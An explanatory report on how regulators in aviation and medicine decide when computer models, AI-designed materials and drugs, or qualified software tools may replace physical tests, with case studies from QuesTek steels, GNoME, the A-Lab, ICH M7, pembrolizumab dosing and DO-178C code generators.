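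Testing is expensive even at the bottom of the pyramid. In *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document*, Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comprehensive set of allowables for one material and process requires more than $1 million and 18 months. They also note that engineers have little physical understanding of how results in one layer determine those in the next, a weakness that the pyramid's good safety record tends to obscure.

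Coupons represent a part only if the factory made both the same way. Tempering a steel at the wrong temperature can greatly change its strength without changing its composition. The manufacturer therefore qualifies a recipe that sets limits on composition, melting, forging and heat treatment, then keeps it fixed. A significant change to any step can require new tests. An AI system that proposes only a chemical formula leaves out the processing steps, which also affect the allowable.

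### Why printed metal is harder

In laser powder bed fusion, the printing method that aviation uses most, a laser melts thin layers of metal powder one on top of another, forming the metal and the part at the same time. A thin branch heats and cools differently from a thick flange, so the grain structure, pores and strength can vary within a single part. Glaessgen and colleagues write that there is also variation from one build to the next, and with the part's position and orientation in the printing chamber, the gas flow and the reuse of powder.

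If an optimiser redraws a printed bracket, the new shape can change the metal's properties, so test coupons printed as plain bars may poorly represent the metal in a curved branch two millimetres thick.

NASA's standard for printed spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030, ties approval to the individual printer. The manufacturer establishes a "qualified material process" for one printer with a specific powder and settings, and a second printer of the same model needs its own. The manufacturer then prints small witness samples alongside the parts and tests them to check that the process has not drifted. For more critical parts, it also prints a first copy and cuts it up to examine the metal inside. A hundred different AI-designed brackets could share one qualified process, but examining a first copy of one would give only weak evidence about the other ninety-nine.

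The FAA leaves even less room for calculation with materials than with whole structures. Glaessgen and colleagues report that the agency's material and manufacturing rules for airframes allow only test data. Even if a manufacturer persuaded the FAA that it could calculate the stress in a printed bracket, it would still have to measure the strength of the metal. The aerospace industry has written advice on meeting the FAA's rules, and AIA's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025) adds steps for parts whose failure would have severe consequences.

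### Two steels designed by computer

The best precedent for testing fewer samples comes from QuesTek Innovations, a small company in Illinois that designs alloys by computer. Its methods are older than today's AI. They use databases of how atoms arrange themselves at different temperatures and compositions, together with physical models of how the resulting particles strengthen a metal. QuesTek designed a stainless steel, Ferrium S53, for aircraft landing gear, to replace steels that need a coating of toxic cadmium. Olson and Liu (2023), in *Genomic Materials Design*, describe it as the first fully computationally designed and qualified material to reach flight. (Olson works for QuesTek as well as MIT.)

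The company also tried to forecast the allowables. Engineers start from the tolerances of the recipe, such as a carbon content that may vary by 0.01% either way. A computer repeatedly draws random values within those tolerances and calculates the properties of the resulting steel, which produces a simulated spread of strengths. *Computational Materials Design* (Olson, 2011) shows an analysis of S53 in which a thousand runs took twelve minutes on a desktop computer. Engineers then shift and stretch the simulated spread until it fits a small set of real measurements, and read off the value that 99% of it exceeds.

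The method needs fewer measurements because the simulation supplies the shape of the tail, so the real samples only have to fix its position and width. In an earlier trial on a turbine disk alloy whose strength was already well known, fifteen measurements put the 1% minimum within 1 ksi of the known value. The method depends on the simulation including every important source of variation. If the simulation only draws random values within tolerances, it will not account for a contaminated crucible, however many draws are made.

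Jung and Tufts describe a forecast of S53's A-basis strength from 30 measurements on three heats. QuesTek later collected more than 1,200 measurements from ten production heats. Kuehmann (2008), in *Ferrium S53 LG Update*, gives the resulting minimums as 280 ksi for tensile strength, where the metal breaks, and 213 ksi for yield strength, where it starts to deform permanently. The forecast was within 1 ksi of the result from the larger dataset.

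The forecast was a real success, but a less demanding one than it sounds. S53 averaged 288 ksi, and a minimum of 280 implies a standard deviation of about 3, as in the example above. For a steel this consistent, applying the ordinary bell-curve formula to the same thirty measurements would typically have given about 279 ksi, give or take 2. The check was also probably not fully independent. Olson's timeline lists eleven production heats, the fourth of which was scrapped because it was out of specification. That leaves exactly ten, so the three heats behind the forecast were probably among those that confirmed it.

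An allowable describes only metal that passes its acceptance tests, and nothing in the three good heats had indicated that the fourth would be scrapped. QuesTek used its models to adjust the process the following month, and the later heats went well. It seems fair to credit the simulation with the quick fix. But a manufacturer that had trusted the forecast and stopped after three heats would have had the same problem in production.

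S53 also fell a little short of its design goals. Its yield strength is 213 ksi, compared with 230 ksi for 300M, the steel it was meant to match. SERDP-ESTCP, the Defense Department's environmental research programmes, found that visible corrosion appeared sooner than the target allowed. Before the first flight, in December 2010, engineers still fatigue-tested a complete landing-gear part and loaded it to its limit and ultimate loads.

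QuesTek's next landing-gear steel, Ferrium M54, went into the hook shank of the US Navy's T-45 trainer, the arm that holds the hook for catching the cable on an aircraft carrier. According to NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study*, QuesTek again predicted the allowables from three 12-ton heats, while the handbook still required ten heats. The prediction gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for three hook shanks and test them on a rig before the steel had handbook approval. The old part had a qualified life of 1,020 landings, and AIST's *QuesTek's High Performance Ferrium® M54® Steel Qualified for Navy T-45 Aircraft* gives 2,300 for the new one, which has the same geometry.

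So nobody waived the seven remaining heats in either case. The forecast reduced the risk of spending money before the data were complete, and let work on the part overlap with work on the metal. Olson and Liu hope for more, and write of replacing statistical inference with "probabilistic science". Two successes by one company are encouraging, but both are high-performance steels. QuesTek's founders started with these steels because researchers had studied them longest and had the best data on them. An AI system searching for unusual alloys would tend to move quickly to materials that are less well studied.

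### How far officials trust simulated metal

Almost two decades after the S53 forecast, simulation has not replaced the samples. Glaessgen and colleagues, who come from NASA, the FAA, other agencies, manufacturers and universities, write that neither regulators nor manufacturers' own chief engineers yet trust models of materials enough to use them in qualification. The document presents their own views, not FAA policy, but its two organisers work at NASA and the FAA, and it is the most detailed account of what would have to change.

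The group proposes five levels of maturity for a simulation:

| Level | What its developers and users have shown | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have defined the models, inputs and outputs, but the predictions are largely unproven | Physical insight only |
| 2 | It can rank options or show trends, with incomplete validation | Informing other work relevant to qualification |
| 3 | They have verified and validated it for limited cases | Mainly research |
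| 4 | They have fully verified and validated it for industry's uses | Guiding design and development, and occasionally qualification |
| 5 | Industry has adopted it widely | Direct use in qualification and certification |

A simulation gets a score on each of eight criteria, including the supporting data, validation, the treatment of uncertainty and an assessment of what could go wrong. Its level is its lowest score. This is strict but sensible, because excellent validation for one alloy doesn't help a user who has no idea how large the errors are for another. The level applies to a particular use of the software, so the same program might reach level 4 for a familiar titanium alloy on a familiar printer and level 1 for a new alloy.

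The group also warns against using learned models outside the range of their training data, which it says may happen when a model is moved from one printer to another. A branching, bone-like part could fall outside that range too, if the model was trained on blocks and bars.

Their plan begins with well-understood printed metals, such as the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V and nickel alloy 718, and with parts whose failure would do little harm. Over the longer term they want "hybrid allowables", in which predictions supplement test data, and shorter test programmes for newly designed alloys. They say they want to make testing smarter rather than replace it. Some of the effort saved on coupon tests would go into validating the models.

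The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has a bolder programme called Structures Uniquely Resolved to Guarantee Endurance. DARPA's *SURGE* describes how researchers would predict the life of each part from data that sensors capture during printing, rather than rely on the printer's qualification. In principle, this would suit one-off AI-designed parts very well.

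So far the public record consists mostly of targets. Texas A&M Engineering's *Transforming the certification process of 3D printed critical components* (2025) says that predicting the life of one part takes a supercomputer 18 months on average, and that DARPA wants it done in three days on a laptop. According to University of Michigan's *Remote repairs* (2025), Auburn University plans to check the predictions by stressing printed parts until they break. That is the right experiment, but the parts it tests are not the ones that will fly, so the researchers will have to show that their method works across many shapes and identifies rare bad parts as well as it predicts the life of typical ones.

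### Materials that AI has discovered

Glaessgen and colleagues want to start with familiar metals, but the best-known AI work on materials searched for new crystals. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal would be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures, with 381,000 on the final list of stable ones. "Stable" here means that the crystal's calculated energy is no higher than that of any mixture of competing compounds, normally at absolute zero. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

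On the same day, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a learned model identified the products from X-ray patterns. Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

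Chemists soon disputed this. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The most common problem was disorder. The computer had predicted crystals in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but in a real powder the two metals often share the same positions at random. The critics thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, which the automated X-ray analysis had not reliably distinguished from the predicted ordered ones.

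Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the automation, but it gives less support to the claim that the materials were novel.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other laboratories had made. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a crystal can be stable, as GNoME predicted, and still have no use.

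A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with specified properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to design a crystal with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals under uniform pressure. Their partners made a tantalum chromium oxide with a measured stiffness of 169 gigapascals. Juelsholt (2025) then argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the disordered form of this oxide had been published in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. Zeni and colleagues had themselves reported that the two metals were disordered in the sample.

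For someone deciding whether to skip a test, the automated laboratory's misidentification of what it had made is more worrying than the lack of novelty, since an old compound can make a perfectly good part. The same arrangement of AI designer and AI inspector could one day supply the evidence for an allowable. Better X-ray software may well fix this particular error. A factory could also send some samples to an independent laboratory, which costs little compared with a heat of steel.

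Faster discovery would not shorten qualification by much. A calculation of stability does not predict how a forged bar will crack after a thousand landings. According to NIST's history of M54 steel, nine years passed between the proposal in January 2007 and the completion of the first production set of hook shanks in December 2015. Choosing the composition took about eight months. Much of the rest was spent on melting, forging, machining and testing, and on waiting for commercial factories to schedule small batches of an unfamiliar steel.

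## Which tests models have replaced for medicines

Engineers can break steel samples without hurting anyone, but the most informative tests of a medicine use people. Drug developers therefore test in stages. They first test a compound on proteins, bacteria and human cells. They then give it to animals, usually a rodent and another species such as dogs or monkeys, to look for toxic effects and choose a safe starting dose for people. A Phase 1 trial tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. A Phase 2 trial looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must allow the human trials to start and later decides whether the company may sell the drug.

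Computer models have replaced a few tests in this sequence, each time for a narrow question.

### Mutagenic impurities

A finished medicine contains traces of chemicals left over from its manufacture, and some chemicals cause mutations that can lead to cancer. The standard way to check whether a chemical causes mutations is the Ames test. A laboratory takes bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need, exposes them to the chemical, and counts the colonies that grow. A bacterium can grow only if a mutation has restored the missing ability, so a large number of colonies means the chemical causes mutations.

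M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), allows software to replace this test. Regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards through the ICH. The current American edition is the FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023).

The company enters the impurity's chemical structure into two programs. One applies chemists' rules about which groups of atoms react with DNA. The other is a statistical model fitted to past Ames results. Each program predicts whether the chemical is mutagenic or flags the structure as too unfamiliar for a prediction.

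The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) requires no further genetic testing if both programs predict that the impurity is harmless and a patient would take no more than 1 mg of it a day. If a program raises an alert, the company can run a real Ames test or keep the impurity below a limit, normally 1.5 micrograms a day for long-term treatment. A real Ames result takes precedence over the software's prediction.

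The predictions do not cover broken chromosomes, a different kind of genetic damage that is outside M7's scope. M7 also applies only to impurities, so the drug itself still goes through laboratory tests. If the structure is too unfamiliar for either program, the company has to assess it further, for example by comparing it with similar chemicals that laboratories have already tested.

*Improvement of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Tools for Predicting Ames Mutagenicity* (Honma et al., 2019) measured how accurately 17 programs predict Ames results, using results for 12,140 chemicals that the software's developers had never seen. Most of the programs correctly identified more than half of the mutagenic chemicals. Overall accuracy reached about 80%, close to the rate at which different laboratories agree on an Ames result.

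Although the programs can miss up to half of the mutagens, most of the impurities they clear are harmless, because most impurities are harmless to begin with. Suppose 150 of 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, and a program catches 60% of those and correctly clears 85% of the rest. It clears about 722 harmless impurities and 60 mutagenic ones, so about 8% of the cleared impurities are mutagenic, compared with 15% of all the impurities. If a second program were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, about 4% of the impurities cleared by both would be mutagenic. But the two programs' errors are probably related, because both rely on largely the same published Ames results.

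Expert review seems to help more than a second program does. *In Silico Methods Combined with Expert Knowledge Rule Out Mutagenic Potential of Pharmaceutical Impurities* (Dobo et al., 2012) surveyed eight drug companies. Of the chemicals that software alone had cleared, 94% were negative in an Ames test. When chemists also reviewed the predictions, the figure rose to 99%. Using several programs instead of one made no significant difference. Lhasa Limited, which supplies two of the programs, teaches in its *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop* (2023) that review is essential for every impurity. The ICH M7 guideline recommends review only where warranted, but the survey supports reviewing every impurity.

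If both programs wrongly cleared a mutagen, a patient's intake could in principle reach 1 mg a day, 667 times the usual limit of 1.5 micrograms. Regulators accept this risk partly because chemists understand well how a molecule's structure makes it react with DNA, so mutagenicity is easier to predict than most other kinds of toxicity.

### Simulated diabetes patients

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and a control algorithm decides how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin can kill, so developers once had to test a new algorithm on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova (UVA/Padova) as a substitute for those animal trials.

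*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator. It contains 300 simulated patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of equations for how sugar enters the blood after a meal, how insulin spreads from under the skin and how the body responds. The numbers in the equations differ between patients and come from measurements on real people. A developer supplies a control algorithm and a schedule of meals. The simulator adds realistic sensor errors, limits the pump to doses it can deliver, and records each patient's blood sugar.

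These records help the FDA decide whether a human trial may begin, but they do not show that the device is safe and effective in people. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev et al., 2010) reports the first such trial. The team had developed the algorithm entirely on the simulator in less than six months; animal trials would have taken years. Twenty adults then spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. The algorithm controlled their insulin for most of one session, and they chose their own doses under a doctor's supervision in the other. They had 23 episodes of low blood sugar at night when they chose their own doses and 5 with the algorithm.

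The supervision was wise, because the simulator was least reliable when blood sugar was low, which is when patients were in the most danger. Dalla Man and colleagues had to revise it after new measurements showed how insulin acts when blood sugar is already low and how other hormones respond (*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, 2014). Commercial systems also needed much larger human trials. Before the FDA authorised Control-IQ, an algorithm that grew out of the Virginia work, researchers tested it in a six-month trial with 168 patients.

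### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Patients used to receive 200 mg every three weeks. Merck wanted to offer 400 mg every six weeks, which halves hospital visits. The average weekly dose is the same, but the amount in the body rises and falls further.

A simple calculation shows by how much. The drug's half-life is about 22 days, so the fraction f that remains after t days is 2^(−t/22). After many doses of size D, the amount in the body just after a dose is

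D + D × f + D × f² + … = D / (1 − f)

For 200 mg every 21 days, f is 0.52. The amount peaks at about 413 mg and falls to 213 mg before the next dose. For 400 mg every 42 days, f is 0.27, so the amount peaks at 545 mg and falls to 145 mg. The new schedule's peak is therefore about a third higher and its low point about a third lower.

The higher peak raised little concern because some trial patients had received 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks. By the same formula, a 75 kg patient on that dose has about 2,100 mg in the body at the peak. It was harder to establish whether the drug would still work near the end of the six weeks. Merck's model used blood concentrations from earlier trials, including how they varied between patients, to predict concentrations on the new schedule. Merck then compared the predictions with data on how concentration had affected tumours and side effects.

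European regulators accepted the new schedule in 2019. The FDA turned down Merck's model-based application in February 2020, then granted accelerated approval in April. By then the agency also had interim results from the KEYNOTE-555 trial, in which 44 patients with melanoma had received the six-weekly dose. Tumours shrank substantially in 39% of them (95% confidence interval 24% to 55%), compared with about a third of patients on the older schedules in an earlier melanoma trial. A trial this small could have detected a collapse in effectiveness but not a modest decline, so the approval still depended mainly on the model.

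The model only had to predict the effect of a new dosing schedule for pembrolizumab, a drug that thousands of people had already taken. The model could not have shown that the drug works against a new type of cancer, let alone that a different antibody works.

### The move away from animal tests

The FDA now wants to replace many more animal tests. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that companies could use methods other than animal tests to support an application for human trials (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*). In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which began with monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made immune proteins such as pembrolizumab) and aimed eventually to make animal studies the exception.

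The FDA calls the alternatives "new approach methodologies". They include computer models, tests on human cells, and organs-on-chips, small devices that keep living cells in organ-like conditions. The FDA's draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (March 2026) sets out four criteria for validating them. The company must define the context of use, meaning the exact question the method will answer and the decision that depends on the answer. It must explain why the result is relevant to human biology. It must characterise the method technically, including its error rates and whether results stay stable with new batches of cells. Finally, it must show that the method is fit for purpose, meaning that it helps the FDA make a decision. If an established test exists, the new method should identify risk at least as well.

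A method for detecting liver damage, for example, should contain the relevant liver cells and measure the substances doctors use as signs of damage. The company should also rule out less obvious errors, such as plastic in the device absorbing the drug and lowering the dose the cells receive.

The draft is less clear about when a company has to meet these criteria. It calls validation critical to establishing reliability, but also allows the FDA to consider unvalidated methods. *Innovation at the FDA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out this ambiguity. The FDA seems to allow such methods because it weighs each result alongside other evidence, so an imperfect method can still answer a specific concern. That is sensible when the method adds evidence, but riskier when a company wants to use it to drop a test. The American Association for Cancer Research (2026) suggested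 that the guidance focus on laboratory methods, since other frameworks already cover computer models.

Animal-rights campaigners object to the standard itself. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) argues that new methods must pass validation to be accepted, while animal tests never had to. The history supports that claim. But if animal tests predict human reactions poorly, the remedy is to compare both methods with what happened in people, rather than to accept another test without validation.

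A 2006 trial shows why the comparison with people matters. Monkeys had tolerated an antibody called TGN1412 at up to 500 times the planned human dose. Six healthy volunteers developed a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes of receiving it, because the antibody's target works differently in humans. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) says that later tests on human blood and immune cells can predict such reactions. But the title of the study it cites on TGN1412 calls whole-blood versions of the test "poorly predictive" for that drug. Even a test that uses human cells can be unreliable, depending on its method.

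The same document reviews the roadmap's first year and rates all eight goals as achieved or exceeded. Some of the ratings are generous. The FDA rates its open database of toxicity results as achieved but says the full version needs more work. It gives the same rating to the reduction in routine six-month monkey studies of antibodies, although the guidance behind it is a draft. The draft would generally replace six-month studies with three-month ones and an assessment of the other evidence. The FDA expects this to save hundreds of monkeys a year but has not yet built the system to count them.

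The potential savings are more in time than in money. According to the FDA, a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each. That comes to at most $7.2 million, or about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million it costs to develop an antibody.

Validated alternatives to animal tests exist for skin allergy and mutagenic impurities, but not for harm to a developing fetus or the effects of taking a drug for years. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) reports that researchers also see few options for long-term organ damage and some cancer risks. These gaps are hard to close because the harm may take months to appear and involve several organs.

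In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. FDA (2026) explains that the rule neither prohibits animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. The agency issued it as a "direct final rule", but will withdraw it if it receives significant adverse comments. Little of the programme was legally settled that autumn:

| Measure | Date | Status in late September 2026 |
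|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | April 2025 | A strategy, not a regulation |
| Guidance on antibody studies | December 2025 | Draft |
| Guidance on validating new methods | March 2026 | Draft |
| Advice on replacing reagents from horseshoe crabs | March 2026 | Final |
| Rule on terminology | September 2026 | Open for comment until 7 December; in force on 4 February 2027 at the earliest |
| FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would require the change in terminology | Senate, December 2025; House, July 2026 | The two chambers had passed different versions |

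### The FDA's seven steps for AI evidence

The FDA also proposed a way to judge evidence from AI models in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. FDA guidance does not bind companies even when final, and a later version may have changed the details.

The draft has an example in which a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so trial participants stay in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The company wants an AI model to identify people who can safely go home. With some invented figures, the seven steps might go as follows:

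1. The company defines the question, which is who can go home after a dose.
2. It defines the context of use. The model will take each participant's age, medical history and laboratory results, and doctors will send home anyone it rates as low-risk.
3. It assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Here both are high, because no other evidence is involved and someone could die at home.
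4. It plans how to establish the model's credibility. The plan describes the training data, sets aside other patients for testing and fixes the acceptable error rate in advance.
5. It carries out the plan. Suppose the model rates 300 of the test patients as low-risk and none of them had the reaction.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of the reaction among low-risk patients could still be 1%, which is too high for a reaction that can kill.

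A failure at the last step does not have to end the project. The company could test more patients, reduce the model's influence by also requiring a doctor's examination, or add a safeguard, such as a nurse who visits each participant at home. It could also abandon the plan.

The framework does not apply to drug discovery. A company may use any AI system to invent a molecule without showing that the system is credible, because the molecule itself goes through the usual tests. This resembles the FAA's treatment of the AI-designed bracket, and it works as long as the tests remain in place. If the company later uses the same system's predictions to argue that a toxicity study is unnecessary, it has to justify those predictions.

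### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib is one of the AI-designed drugs furthest along in development. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a promising target and another to generate molecules to block it. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months.

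*A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase 2a trial, which mainly tested safety. Seventy-one patients in China were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving which. Side effects or other medical problems occurred in 12 of 17 patients on placebo and 15 of 18 on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day. Patients stopped treatment most often because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

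The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals for these changes were 11 to 186 ml and −116 to 76 ml. The difference between the groups was about 119 ml, and combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 ml, which narrowly includes zero. The figure also comes from the best of three dosing groups, so luck may have inflated it. The result is promising enough to justify a larger trial, but too weak to justify skipping one. Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

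*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded (88%, 95% confidence interval 68% to 97%), which is well above the historical average. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded (40%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 74%), which is about the same as for other drugs. Both samples are small, and the Phase 2 interval is so wide that AI could be much better or much worse than human chemists.

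If the pattern holds, a plausible explanation is that models have more to learn from when predicting Phase 1 results than Phase 2 results. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is poisonous, and models can learn these from many earlier molecules. Success in Phase 2 also depends on whether blocking the chosen target helps patients, and models have far fewer examples of that to learn from.

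The failures fit this explanation fairly well. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe in a Phase 2a trial in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Recursion used AI to match an existing compound, REC-994, with a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Scans after a year looked encouraging, but the company dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm the trend. In an earlier failure, development of DSP-1181, which Exscientia helped design with AI, stopped after Phase 1.

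In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a computer-designed drug, had succeeded in two large Phase 3 trials for psoriasis. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

### Why human trials remain

More than 90% of drugs that clear animal studies never win approval, according to FDA (2026), often because human trials show that they are unsafe or do not work. The FDA uses this figure to argue for better tests before human trials. The figure is limited evidence against animal tests, because it excludes the dangerous drugs that those tests stopped. Many of the drugs it does count failed because they did not work, which animal toxicity studies are not meant to determine.

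The figure is a stronger argument for keeping human trials. Fewer than ten of every 100 drugs that pass animal tests eventually win approval. Even if a new method halved the failures, more than 40 drugs would still fail, and only human trials would identify them.

Supporters of simulated trials argue that models could at least reduce the number of patients. Morgan Lewis mentions the possibility of "digital twins", computer models of individual patients, replacing some trial participants. A company called Unlearn has a more cautious version, which the European Medicines Agency endorsed in 2022 for some uses. A model trained on past patients predicts how each new participant would fare on placebo, and the statisticians adjust the results for that prediction. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is r, the number of patients needed falls to

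n × (1 − r²)

where n is the number needed without the model. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial of 400 patients could shrink to 300. The trial still assigns real patients at random to the drug or the placebo, so a poor model saves fewer patients but does not make a useless drug look effective.

Replacing the patients who take the drug is much harder to justify. The equations behind the simulated diabetes patients describe the response to insulin, which doctors had used since the 1920s, and Merck had years of data on pembrolizumab. A new molecule has no such data until people have taken it. A model trained on records of lung disease may well predict how a patient's breathing will decline on placebo, but before Insilico's trials, those records included nobody who had taken rentosertib.

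## How software earns exemption from tests

A program is easier to examine than a new drug because engineers can read every line before it runs, while nobody can be sure what a drug will do in a patient until a patient takes it. Manufacturers were using automatic tools to write flight software long before language models existed, so aviation regulators have specified in unusual detail when a company may trust such a tool and skip some of the checks.

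The main standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the regulations and requires manufacturers that choose it to follow it in full.

### What DO-178C demands

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels based on what could happen if it failed. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that software whose failure would be more dangerous needs more testing.

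| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for B, and each condition must change the outcome of its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | As for C, and every decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No measurement of the code, but engineers test the main requirements |
| E | None | No testing |

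Engineers write the requirements in two layers. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe each piece in enough detail for someone to program it. A programmer then writes the source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the flight computer runs.

Suppose the software lets an engine's thrust reverser open only if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is at idle or a technician has switched on a maintenance mode. One test in which the reverser opens could be enough to run every statement. Level B also needs a test in which it stays shut. Level A needs at least four of the eight possible combinations:

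| Wheels on ground | Throttle at idle | Maintenance mode | Reverser may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the wheels, so they show that the wheels affect the result. Other pairs of rows do the same for the throttle and the maintenance mode. If a programmer forgot to check the wheels, the test in the second row would fail, but a poorly chosen pair of tests at level B could still pass.

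Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a gap in the requirements or functionality nobody asked for. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. It also reports that no fatal accident since 1992, when the previous version of the standard appeared, had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Errors found in service tend to be in the requirements themselves.

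### When a tool needs approval

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. According to Rapita Systems, a manufacturer has to qualify a tool (get it approved for a particular use) if it does work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If engineers check the output in full with the usual reviews and tests, the tool needs no approval, however unreliable it is.

The strictness of the approval depends on what an error in the tool's output could do. A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, while a checking tool can only miss an existing one. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A generator needs TQL-1 to write level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. A checking tool normally needs only TQL-5, but for level A or B software it needs TQL-4 if the manufacturer also uses its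 results to skip a check that the tool does not perform.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that a company can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any information from the vendor, by showing that the tool does what the company needs on the company's own computers. He compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the flight software itself. The generator's developer writes detailed requirements for it, reviews its design and tests it against every requirement.

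*TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (Taft, 2016) shows what such requirements look like. Taft's company, AdaCore, makes QGen, which turns diagrams of control systems into code. QGen's requirements set out the exact code for a common block that keeps a signal within limits: the output is the lower limit if the input is below it, the upper limit if the input is above it, and otherwise the input itself. Testers check that the generated code follows this pattern and behaves like a simulation of the diagram.

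Every kind of block needs rules like these, and so does every shortcut the generator takes to make the code faster. QGen had about 50,000 lines of handwritten code and about 50,000 more produced by another program. Taft suggested a figure of $50 a line, which would put the total between $2.5 million and $5 million.

### Which checks an approved generator removes

The best-known approved generator is probably KCG, part of SCADE Suite. Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE* reports that regulators had qualified earlier versions for level A software on more than 25 aircraft programmes by about 2008. Thales has its own TQL-2 qualified generator for level B software, according to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017).

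With KCG, engineers draw a diagram that replaces the low-level requirements, and the tool translates it into C code. According to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite*, which goes through the standard's objectives one by one, engineers no longer review the source code to check that it matches the diagram, is consistent, or traces back to the requirements. They write tests from the high-level requirements and run them first on a simulation of the diagram. If these tests exercise the whole diagram, they do not have to write another set for the low-level requirements.

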